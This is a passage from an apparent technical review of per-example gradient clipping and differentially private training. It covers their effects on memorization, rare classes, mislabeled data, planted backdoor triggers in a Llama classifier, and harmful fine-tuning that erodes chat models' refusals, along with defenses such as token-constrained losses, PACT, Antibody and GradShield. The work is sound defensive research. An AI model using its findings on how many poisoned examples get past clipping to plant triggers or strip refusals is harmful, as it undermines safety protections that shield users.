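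With no noise (σ = 0), which leaves only clipping, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At σ = 0.1, a fact had to appear 7 or 30 times per epoch (the paper gives both figures). At σ = 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 30, it took 60 appearances. At σ = 0.7 and above, the model learned none of the facts. Evidently the noise prevented GPT-2 from learning them, since it learned them with clipping alone.

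The problem is probably smaller in large private runs than in this experiment. The invented facts made up only 580 sentences per epoch, and noise is much easier to overcome with big batches from a big dataset. The experiment also tested only new facts. A GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse than the pretrained one, so pretraining helped the model learn despite the noise.

Noise can also make a model less certain about the next token. Ramesh and colleagues measured this in GPT-J by counting how many of the most likely tokens were needed to cover 90% of the probability. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 15%, the count is 3. They also calculated e raised to the entropy of the prediction, which estimates how many tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Both numbers were higher in the private models, and stronger privacy raised them further.

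Flatter predictions can cause errors even when the right token still ranks first, because text generators usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. On the old articles, however, the predictions became flatter but the text was no less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that private training preserved the order of the likely tokens on the old articles but changed it on the new ones. They compared the sets of tokens that covered 90% of the probability in the private and non-private models. At ε = 16, the overlap was 0.71 on old articles and 0.62 on new ones (1 means identical sets).

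That difference is fairly small and has a simpler explanation. The non-private model had learned more from the new articles, so its predictions on them would differ from the private model's even if private training had disturbed nothing. The GPT-J comparison also used clipping and noise together, so it can't isolate the effect of clipping.

A toy model shows how noise alone, without clipping, can produce false statements. The model learns three-word statements about people, foods and places by counting which word follows which. Adding random noise to the counts gave word pairs absent from the training data a positive probability, and the share of false statements rose with the noise. This setup is very different from fine-tuning a large model.

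Private training from scratch seems to hurt performance more than private fine-tuning does. Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, entirely with DP-SGD at ε = 2. It scored 43.2 on the AI articles and 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 for the similar-sized Gemma 3. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had not been trained on them. The gap is large, though the models differ in more than privacy. It suggests why starting from a non-private model is so useful, since that model already has most of its knowledge before clipping and noise begin.

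### Rare groups and hard classes

An average score can hide losses that fall mainly on a few kinds of input. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that private training reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Both the clipping and the added noise in DP-SGD can contribute to this.

Suppose a batch holds 990 common examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 rare ones with gradients of length 10, because the model still handles the rare ones badly. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the common gradients unchanged and shortens the rare ones by 90%. If the gradients within each group all point in the same direction, the common group contributes 990 to the sum and the rare group 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each direction barely affects the common group's contribution but is half as large as the rare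 group's.

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, measured the clipping part of this for each class. They define the retained weight of class y as

w_y(C) = (1/n_y) · Σ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

where the sum runs over the n_y examples in the class. It is the average fraction of each gradient's length that survives clipping. In the batch of 1,000, the common class has a retained weight of 1 and the rare class 0.1.

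The main experiments fine-tuned vision transformers on SUN397, an unbalanced set of about 87,000 photographs in 397 kinds of scene. They trained the new output layer and a few scaling parameters inside the network, using a private version of Adam that clips gradients and adds noise. With a low clipping threshold, hard classes, on which the model was less accurate, kept much less of their gradient than easy ones. A higher threshold restored much of the accuracy on hard classes and slightly reduced it on easy ones. These differences were greatest under strong privacy and with weaker pretrained models.

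The best threshold therefore depended on the task. Stronger privacy requires more noise, and because the noise scales with C, one would expect a lower threshold to work better. Rehn and colleagues often found the opposite. They derive the threshold that minimizes the error in a single clipped and noisy gradient. If m examples are long enough to be clipped, all point the same way and have an average length ℓ, that threshold is

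C = m²ℓ / (m² + σ²d)

where d is the number of trained weights. With m = 100, ℓ = 5 and σ²d = 10,000, the best threshold is 2.5. Doubling σ²d lowers it to 1.7. But a noisier model also learns less, so more of its examples keep long gradients. If the average length doubles to 10 as well, the best threshold rises to 3.3.

Li and colleagues recommended very low clipping thresholds, which worked best for their language models, but Rehn and colleagues found that low thresholds worked well only when the task was easy enough for the pretrained model. When Rehn and colleagues trained all the weights of larger image models, high thresholds did better on both easy and hard tasks. AUTO-S, an automatic method that behaves like a very low threshold, did clearly worse than a tuned threshold on their harder datasets, especially under strong privacy.

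The classes in these experiments were new to the model, whose output layer started at zero. The results are therefore evidence that the model learned some classes better than others, but they do not show that private fine-tuning erases rare skills the model already had. Clipping might affect those skills only after other data have damaged them, by limiting how much training repairs them, as with refusals. To test this, researchers would need to score rare cases separately before and after private fine-tuning, with a non-private run for comparison.

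### Memorized text

The best evidence for what clipping does without noise comes from speech recognition. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, planted recordings in a fine-tuning set and measured how well the model remembered them. In each recording, a computer voice read seven random words at four times normal speed. The speed was important because a good model can transcribe ordinary speech it has never heard, but it fails on speech this fast unless it has memorized the recording.

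They ranked each planted recording against 20,000 similar recordings that the model had not seen, with the lowest transcription error first. Their measure, called exposure, is

log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank)

Exposure measures how much a model has memorized a planted recording. It is 14.3 for a recording that ranks above all the others and 1 for one in the middle of the ranking. In ordinary training, recordings that appeared 16 times nearly always reached the maximum exposure in the 600-million-parameter model. With per-example clipping and no noise, exposure fell to about 1 in both models, even for recordings that appeared 16 times, which means the models had memorized almost nothing about them.

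Wang and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive method, a form of microbatch clipping that averages the gradients of the four examples on each processor core and then clips the average.

| Measure | Model size | Ordinary training | Per-example clipping | Clipping averages of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 300 million | 4.44% | 4.95% | 4.57% |
| Word error rate | 600 million | 4.00% | 4.09% | 3.87% |
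| Training steps per second | 300 million | 2.50 | 1.74 | 2.55 |
| Training steps per second | 600 million | 2.03 | 0.95 | 1.96 |

Per-example clipping apparently limited what the larger model learned from unusual examples in particular. With clipping, the model forgot the planted recordings but transcribed normal speech almost as well as it did without clipping, so a general failure to learn cannot explain the forgetting. Wang and colleagues did not report gradient lengths, but recordings that the model transcribes so badly would normally have long gradients.

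Averaging gradients before clipping protected recordings that appeared only a few times about as well as per-example clipping did, but gave weaker protection to those that appeared often. This may be because a single recording can then have more influence on the batch average. Per-example clipping limits each recording's contribution to C/B. With groups of four, only B/4 clipped gradients are averaged, so a recording that dominates its group can contribute up to 4C/B. Wang and colleagues report that protection weakens further as the groups grow.

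In the GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, clipping alone did not stop the model from learning facts that appeared once per epoch. Dataset size may explain the difference. The planted recordings were a tiny part of a large speech dataset, whereas each invented fact was a noticeable share of a small one. Limiting every example's gradient to length C does little to suppress an example's influence when there are few others to outweigh it.

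LoRA can also reduce memorization, which makes it harder to attribute low memorization in a private LoRA run to clipping. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) planted real medical records in fine-tuning data. They split the data among three participants who trained a shared model without exchanging their records, then prompted the model with the start of each record to test whether it would reproduce the next 50 tokens. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA cut memorization by up to ten times with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B. LoRA also reduced memorization when one party trained on all the data. A fair test of clipping would therefore compare LoRA runs with and without clipping.

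## Clipping as protection against mislabeled, poisoned and harmful examples

Per-example clipping can stop a few bad examples from steering a model, but it does much less against many bad examples that push it in the same direction. Robust training, which tries to learn well from data containing errors or deliberate sabotage, limits gradients largely because one example with a very long gradient can dominate a batch's average, as private training does. Private training clips that gradient so that noise can hide whether the example was present. Robust training clips it because the example may be wrong, and doesn't need the noise.

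### Outliers in ordinary data

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, use per-example clipping without noise to handle heavy-tailed gradients. In heavy-tailed data, extreme values are so common that the variance may be infinite, and then the plain average of a batch has an infinite expected squared error however large the batch is. They assume only that, for some p above 1 and up to 2, the mean of ‖g‖^p is at most M^p. A lower p allows heavier tails. For a batch of B examples, their estimate of the gradient is

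G = (1/B) · Σₖ gₖ · min(1, M·k^(1/p)/‖gₖ‖)

where k is the example's position in the batch. The threshold rises with k: for p = 2 it is M for the first example and 8M for the 64th. A higher threshold cuts less off the long gradients but lets more randomness through. Raising it at this rate makes both errors shrink equally fast as the batch grows.

Their main theorem covers any learning rate η below 1/L, where L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. After T steps, the average squared length of that gradient is, in expectation, at most

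2Δ/(ηT) + 8M² / B^(2(p−1)/p)

where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss. The first term vanishes with more steps and the second with larger batches. An eightfold larger batch divides the second term by 8 when p = 2, by 4 when p = 1.5 and by 2 when p = 1.2. Another theorem gives nearly the same bound for a single run with high probability, at the cost of some logarithmic factors.

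Koloskova and colleagues showed that the bias from a fixed threshold can persist at any batch size. Nobile and Grohs avoid this by using a rising threshold. Private training could do the same, but it would need more noise, because the noise would have to match the highest threshold in the batch. With 1,024 examples and p = 2, the highest threshold is 32 times the first.

In practice, a fixed threshold worked slightly better. Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an image-classification network, from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They used thresholds of 45 for per-example clipping and 15 for batch clipping.

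| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 81.0% | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Batch clipping | 81.2% | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
| Per-example clipping | 88.9% | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping was still more than five points ahead on validation images after all three methods had trained for 119 minutes. It also raised training accuracy, so the improvement did not come from making the network learn less. Batch clipping changed almost nothing because it shortened only about one update in 700. Per-example clipping shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in a typical batch, and Nobile and Grohs suggest that these outliers had been making the updates noisy. On GPT-2, the extra computing time outweighed the gains.

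These pictures had their normal labels, and the network had no earlier behavior to preserve. But the result shows that per-example clipping can limit the influence of unusual examples without slowing the learning of everything else, as it would need to do to protect a model's refusals.

### Wrong labels

Clipping does not necessarily protect a model against mislabeled data, even though it limits the influence of any one example. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear classifiers trained on one example at a time, where batch clipping and per-example clipping are the same operation.

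Let q be the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label. The usual loss is −log q, and its gradient is 1 − q times a factor that depends on the input. If that factor has the same length for every example, clipping caps 1 − q. A mislabeled example with very small q then still contributes a gradient at the cap, however small q is. Menon and colleagues show that on some datasets, a linear classifier could be perfect with clean labels, but random label errors make the best classifier under the capped loss no better than guessing.

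Their variant caps a different part of the gradient, the slope of −log q with respect to q. This slope is −1/q, which grows in size without limit as q approaches zero. The variant limits its size to τ and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged, so the multiplier becomes (1 − q) · min(1, τq), which is close to zero for very small q.

| Probability of the recorded label | No clipping | Clipping at 0.5 | Variant with τ = 10 |
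|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Standard clipping treats the last two examples alike. With the variant, the model learns at full strength from a label to which it assigns a low probability, but learns almost nothing from one to which it assigns a probability near zero.

Menon and colleagues then trained a larger image network on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels replaced at random. They clipped the gradient of the whole batch at 0.1, so the experiment did not test per-example clipping.

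| Share of labels corrupted | Usual loss | Batch clipping | Variant with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

Batch clipping lowered accuracy at every level of label noise except the highest. On CIFAR-100 it cut accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with clean labels, so the threshold was probably too low for the network to learn properly. The variant did far better, as the proof gives a reason to expect.

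Per-example clipping has protected against label errors somewhat better than the worst case suggests. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats. They added mislabeled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data, which lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its original value. Per-example clipping at C = 4, without noise, reduced this drop to 1.1%. Adding noise did not help further.

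The variant might protect refusals better than ordinary clipping, though Menon and colleagues tested only classifiers. An aligned model gives a very low probability to the opening words of a harmful answer, so the variant would nearly eliminate their effect on training. It would do the same to other very unlikely openings, including some that a developer wants the model to learn. The protection could also fail abruptly, because if other examples weaken the model's refusals, harmful openings become more probable and the variant no longer reduces their effect.

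### What privacy guarantees against several planted examples

Label errors are usually accidents, whereas in data poisoning someone plants examples in the training set to produce a behavior they want. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the outcome of training, so it also limits the effect of one planted example. The limit for several examples follows by adding them one at a time.

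Let P₀ be the probability of some bad outcome when private training uses only the clean data, and Pₖ the probability after someone adds k examples. The definition of differential privacy gives P₁ ≤ e^ε·P₀ + δ. Applying it again gives

P₂ ≤ e^ε·P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε)·P₀ + (e^ε + 1)·δ

and after k additions

Pₖ ≤ e^(kε)·P₀ + δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With k planted examples, epsilon therefore grows to kε, and the factor limiting how much an outcome's probability can increase becomes e^(kε). Delta grows nearly as fast as this factor. At ε = 1 with six planted examples, the factor is about 403 and delta is 234 times larger. The probability of a bad outcome could then rise from 0.1% to about 40%. This is a weak limit, and it disappears for any outcome whose probability started above about 0.25%. With 67 planted examples, the factor is about 10²⁹, which is too large to guarantee anything.

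Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the bound to derive the minimum number of examples an attacker must poison. Suppose an attacker wants to reduce the model's average error on the attacker's chosen labels, or another measure of distance from the goal, to 1/r of its original value. When δ = 0, this takes at least (ln r)/ε poisoned examples. A thousandfold reduction needs at least seven examples at ε = 1, but one might be enough at ε = 8. DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the bound further.

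These are limits on the worst case, and real attacks can fall well short of them. When Ma and colleagues attacked two other kinds of private training, which add noise to the loss function or to the finished model, the attacks achieved less than the theory allowed. A model may therefore still be protected when the guarantee is too weak to limit attacks, but that protection has to come from how the training works, and only experiments can measure it.

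### A planted trigger in a language model

*Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed private training as a defense against planted triggers in text. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this defense on a much larger language model in *AMULET*, a paper on the software library of the same name, which checks how a defense against one risk affects others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA and a new output layer to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, using the SST-2 dataset of 67,349 training sentences and 872 test sentences.

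The attack inserts a fixed, meaningless string (the trigger) into some of the training sentences and gives those sentences the same label. If it works, the model assigns that label to any sentence containing the trigger but classifies other sentences normally. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of test sentences with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. It does not measure refusals or harmful answers.

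Waheed and colleagues repeated each configuration five times. The accuracy columns are for sentences without the trigger.

| Planted examples | ASR, ordinary training | ASR at ε = 8 | ASR at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
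| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

An ordinary model trained on clean data was 95.8% accurate. Private training therefore lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. It reduced the attack success rate by more than 95 points with 67 planted examples, but hardly at all with 3,367.

Waheed and colleagues write that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound. Protection does fade as the number of planted examples grows, as the bound predicts, but the bound cannot explain the size of the effect. With 67 planted examples, it guarantees nothing even at ε = 1, where the factor is 10²⁹, and at ε = 8 the factor is about 10²³³. The ASR at the two budgets differed by less than two points, and something other than the guarantee stopped the trigger at both.

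The remaining explanations are clipping, noise and learning less, which the experiment did not separate. The small difference between the two budgets suggests that extra noise had little effect, assuming both used the same clipping threshold. Learning less is a plausible explanation at ε = 1. That model misclassified about 10% of ordinary sentences but gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of sentences with the trigger, so it may have favored the other label in general. At ε = 8, accuracy was within two points of the baseline, which makes a general failure to learn less plausible. However, the pattern in the 67 poisoned examples was far rarer than sentiment, and an ordinary run that stopped early might also have missed it.

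Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a content-based defense that did not weaken in the same way. ONION uses a language model to identify words that don't fit their context, then deletes them from both the training data and new inputs. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every number of planted examples, and lowered accuracy by about two points.

### Why many similar examples get through

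Clipping limits each example separately, so the most a group of examples can contribute grows in proportion to its size. If clipping shortens every gradient to C, 67 planted examples make up 0.1% of the total gradient length and 3,367 make up 5%. Lowering C further shortens all the gradients by the same factor, so the planted examples' share stays the same.

Even with clipping, five percent of the examples can be enough to control how a model responds to a trigger. Ordinary sentences do not contain the trigger, so their gradients do little to oppose what the model learns about it. By contrast, in the earlier examples with three targets, clipping weakened the minority because the majority's gradients pointed in the opposite direction.

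Suppose a single weight determines how the model responds to the trigger, and only planted examples affect that weight. Training takes 1,000 steps of plain DP-SGD with batches of 1,000 and σ = 1. With one planted example in each batch, the planted examples can move the weight by at most ηC in total. With 50 in each batch, they can move it by up to 50ηC, which may be more than enough to learn the trigger. The noise moves the weight by only about 0.03ηC in either case. A language model has no such single weight, but the arithmetic shows why noise can't be relied on against planted examples, because they push the same way at every step while the noise mostly cancels.

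In a more extreme case, Hong and colleagues attacked their dress-and-coat classifier with thousands of planted pictures, nearly all copies of the same unnatural image. When the planted pictures equaled 40% of the clean data, the classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy under ordinary training and slightly more, 21.7%, under per-example clipping at C = 2.

### Did clipping or noise do the work?

Hong and colleagues varied clipping and noise separately, so their study is more informative about DP-SGD than Amulet's on this point, although their models were small. In their main tests, an attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular input by planting an example that looks normal and has a correct label but shifts the model's decision about that input. The training program adds this example to the data while retraining a model that has already learned the task.

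Poisoned examples are easy to clip during retraining because the model already handles the clean data, so the clean gradients are short. In one successful attack, the gradients of the poisoned data were on average 7.5 times as long as those of the clean data, compared with 1.1 times as long under DP-SGD.

Clipping alone often gave enough protection against a single planted example. On a dataset of customer purchases, it lowered the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy, so the drop may be due more to failed learning than to protection.

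Clipping did not stop attackers who planted several examples. On the purchase data, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every threshold. Lowering the threshold, C, from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced the attack's success to 7.1% in a linear model and 0% in a small neural network, but the models also lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, which left them no longer useful.

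The test closest to private fine-tuning started from an ordinary model and used DP-SGD only for the retraining, with C = 4 and σ = 0.01. This is too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The attack's success rate fell from 46.6% to 17.8% with one planted example and from 100% to 61.6% with several.

Amulet summarizes this work as showing that the benefit came from clipping alone, at privacy budgets too loose to certify anything. That is about right for random label errors and mostly right for single planted examples, but too simple for attacks that use several examples. Clipping alone made those attacks harder but didn't stop them, and noise stopped them only by ruining the model.

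Waheed and colleagues also cite Oprea and Jagielski (2021), *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, as evidence that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones. Oprea and Jagielski used objective perturbation rather than DP-SGD. This method adds noise to the loss function and clips no gradients. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and planted five mislabeled copies of the digit they wanted it to misclassify.

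The vulnerability score compares the private model's loss on the target with the damage that the same attack does to an ordinary model. A score of 0 means that the defense removed all the damage, and 1 means that it made no difference. The median score was 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so scores were worse with stronger privacy. But the score counts all of the private model's extra loss on the target, including loss that it would have had without an attack. The digits that poisoning affected most were also the ones that private training most often got wrong by itself. The extra loss matters to anyone who needs the right answer on those digits, whatever its cause, but the score doesn't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of private training.

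Oprea and Jagielski then tested clipping without noise.

| Clipping threshold C | Accuracy | Median vulnerability score | Cases better than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | Fewer than 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

Ordinary training reached 95.7% accuracy. At C = 0.2, clipping removed about three quarters of the damage in the median case and lowered accuracy by one point. At the lowest threshold, it did more harm than good. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping, rather than privacy itself, probably explains much of DP-SGD's success against poisoning. Their results support a weaker claim, because clipping helped in about half the cases and the threshold had to suit the task.

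### From planted triggers to harmful fine-tuning

None of these experiments used DP-SGD to fine-tune an aligned chat model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. The most useful distinction in making that inference is between a dataset with a few stray harmful examples and one with many.

Suppose a company privately fine-tunes a chat model on 10,000 customer conversations, ten of which contain harmful answers. In batches of 1,000, each batch includes about one harmful conversation. The aligned model assigns such answers low probability, so their gradients will often be large. Clipping will limit each of them to at most 0.1% of the batch total if the other gradients also reach the threshold. This resembles the case in Amulet with 67 planted examples, where the trigger almost completely failed.

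If a tenth of the conversations are harmful, each batch has about 100 of them, all pushing the model toward compliance. After clipping, they still make up a tenth of the total. In Amulet, a 5% share was enough for the trigger to work nearly every time. Private training on such a dataset would probably slow the loss of refusals but not prevent it.

These numbers may not apply to refusals. Llama had to learn the trigger from scratch, whereas a chat model can already produce harmful answers because of its pretraining and may need little further training to start giving them. Ordinary customer conversations might also add to the effect of the harmful ones, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Both differences suggest that refusals could fail at a smaller share of bad examples than the trigger needed. On the other hand, Peng and colleagues found that a model kept its refusals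 when its fine-tuning data contained as many safe examples as harmful ones. A company can add safe examples to counteract the harmful ones, whereas the film-review data contained nothing to counteract the trigger.

The privacy guarantee gives some protection against a single stray example. If private training on the other 9,999 conversations would destroy the model's refusals in 1% of runs, then at ε = 1 adding the stray example can raise that to at most 2.7%, plus δ. The guarantee doesn't help if the other conversations would destroy the refusals anyway.

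Clipping protects better against harmful examples included by accident than against deliberate attacks. Harmful conversations that get past a filter are likely to be rare and to have large gradients, so clipping reduces their effect. But someone who supplies the whole fine-tuning dataset can include as many harmful examples as they like, and limiting the influence of each one does little to stop them.

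## Safety methods that limit what each example can change

Clipping depends only on a gradient's length, so it shortens a harmful gradient and an equally long harmless one by the same factor. Several methods for fine-tuning aligned models also limit what an example can change, but they decide what to limit using a safety reference, such as a frozen copy of the aligned model, a set of harmful requests paired with refusals, or a single request the model should refuse. None of the experiments below used DP-SGD, so they are evidence about the effect of adding a safety reference to a limit, not about private training.

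### Limits on the first few tokens

A refusal depends heavily on its opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but starting each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens of its answers.

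The paper therefore changes the loss so that these tokens cannot move far. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a token of the target answer, and p₀ the probability that the aligned model gives to it. The usual loss for the token is −log p. The constrained loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p₀/p)^β)

where β sets how tight the limit is. As log p rises, the usual loss falls at a rate of 1. The constrained loss falls at a rate of

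w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

so its gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by w. At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1, which means that training begins as normal. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, w shrinks toward zero. If the token becomes less likely, w rises toward 2. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* sets β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights.

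| Token's probability compared with the aligned model's | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.03 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The tight limits cover the opening tokens because harmful training changes them most, and the loose limit on later tokens leaves room to learn the new task. Since the weight depends on a ratio, it mainly restrains tokens to which the aligned model gave low probability. A token that starts at 50% probability can at most double in probability, so its weight never falls below 0.40. A token in positions 2 to 5 that rises from 0.1% to 1% loses 98% of its weight.

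Per-example clipping would also shorten the gradient of a harmful example, but it scales every answer token's contribution equally, so the opening words keep their share of the gradient. Clipping lets the example contribute a gradient of length up to C at every step throughout training, whereas the token weight falls almost to zero once the opening has shifted.

Later tests found weaker protection than the original tests had. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested the constrained loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and also tested it on two newer models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several models with LoRA on grade-school math problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data.

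| Test | Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR, usual loss | ASR, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Original paper | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| An and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples | 87.8% | 25.2% |
| An and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math, 10% harmful | 94.5% | 80.0% |
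| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Math, 10% harmful | 86.0% | 42.5% |

The results on dialogue summaries matter most here because that dataset is harmless. An and colleagues reproduced the damage almost exactly but found hardly any protection. The results also depend on the list of requests. The last two rows use HarmBench. On another list, StrongREJECT, the constrained loss lowered Qwen's ASR from 71.3% to 10.9%.

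The constrained loss can also prevent learning. Qwen's math accuracy was 56.6% before fine-tuning, 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 56.0% after fine-tuning with the constrained loss. The solutions in the training data may begin in ways the aligned model was unlikely to produce, and the loss restrains such openings even when they are harmless.

An and colleagues criticize the fixed positions because harmful content can appear later in an answer. Their method compares an aligned reference model with one they deliberately made unsafe, and suppresses learning on tokens to which the unsafe model assigns much higher probability than the aligned one does. On the harmful examples, it reduced Llama's attack success rate to 2.1%. The method requires a second reference model, the unsafe one, which has to cover the kinds of harm in the data.

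PACT, a method by Wang and colleagues, constrains predictions for particular words instead of positions. It keeps the model's predictions for 50 specific tokens, including "I" and "cannot", close to the aligned model's throughout the answer. With PACT, Qwen's attack success rate on HarmBench fell to 29.5%, and its math accuracy was 80.9%.

Most of PACT's benefit seems to come from correcting the reference model's predictions rather than from choosing which tokens to penalize. In a test on news classification, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73.0%, and restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens brought it to 51.5%, and correcting the reference model's predictions brought it to 10.5%. The correction is needed because an aligned model becomes less likely to refuse after it reads a harmful request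 and the beginning of a compliant answer. PACT therefore mixes in the model's predictions from the answer alone, without the request.

### Lower weights for suspect examples

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reduce the weight of whole examples. For each example in a batch, the program calculates how likely the current model is to give the target answer and how likely it is to give a stock refusal to the same prompt. The example's score is

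r = log( P(target answer) / P(refusal) )

and its weight is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over the batch, where a smaller τ makes the differences sharper. An aligned model is more likely to refuse a harmful request than to comply, so harmful examples score low. With τ = 1 and three examples scoring 2, 2 and −1, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If standard clipping cut the gradients of all three to the same length, the harmful one would still count for a third.

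The weights always sum to 1, so a batch of only harmful examples would still produce a full-strength update. Answer length could also be a problem, because the derivation assumes answers of similar length and every extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer. Unless the code corrects for this, one-word answers would tend to get high weights, and those answers did the most damage in the experiments by Bach and colleagues.

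The model being trained produces the scores, so they become less reliable if its refusals weaken. Antibody therefore prepares the model before fine-tuning, using separate datasets of refusals and harmful answers. This stage flattens the loss on harmful answers around the model's weights and trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated training step on harmful answers. To a first approximation, the stage penalizes the length of the harmful gradient, according to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why such defenses erode under continued training.

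Antibody therefore combines poorly with clipping. After Antibody's preparation, gradients from harmful examples start out short, so standard clipping would leave them unchanged while shortening longer gradients from harmless examples. An automatic method such as AUTO-S might even lengthen the harmful gradients.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on a Llama-2-7B that they had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 80% of them math problems and 20% harmful. The ASR was 23.9% with ordinary training and 5.9% with Lisa, an older defense that alternates between the user's data and safety data. With Antibody, the ASR was 1.2%, and math accuracy rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. Antibody was much less effective on open-ended instructions, where its ASR was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 11.4% for Lisa.

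In the math test, flattening the harmful loss cut the ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%, about half of the total reduction. The example weights lowered it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%. Limiting each example's influence therefore accounted for a substantial part of the reduction, but preparing the model beforehand to resist also helped.

### Removing examples by their effect on refusals

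Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, remove suspect examples altogether. They need a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights, so they use the model's preference for starting its answer to a harmful request with "I" instead of "Sure". The gradient of this preference, s, points in the direction that strengthens refusals. Each training example with gradient g then gets the score

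g · s = ‖g‖ · ‖s‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Training moves the weights against g, so a high score means that learning the example would weaken refusals.

This score depends on both the length and the direction of an example's gradient. Suppose s has length 1. An example whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.01 with s scores 0.1, while one whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.3. GradShield would remove the second, more harmful example first, whereas clipping at C = 1 would leave its gradient unchanged and shorten the other's by 90%.

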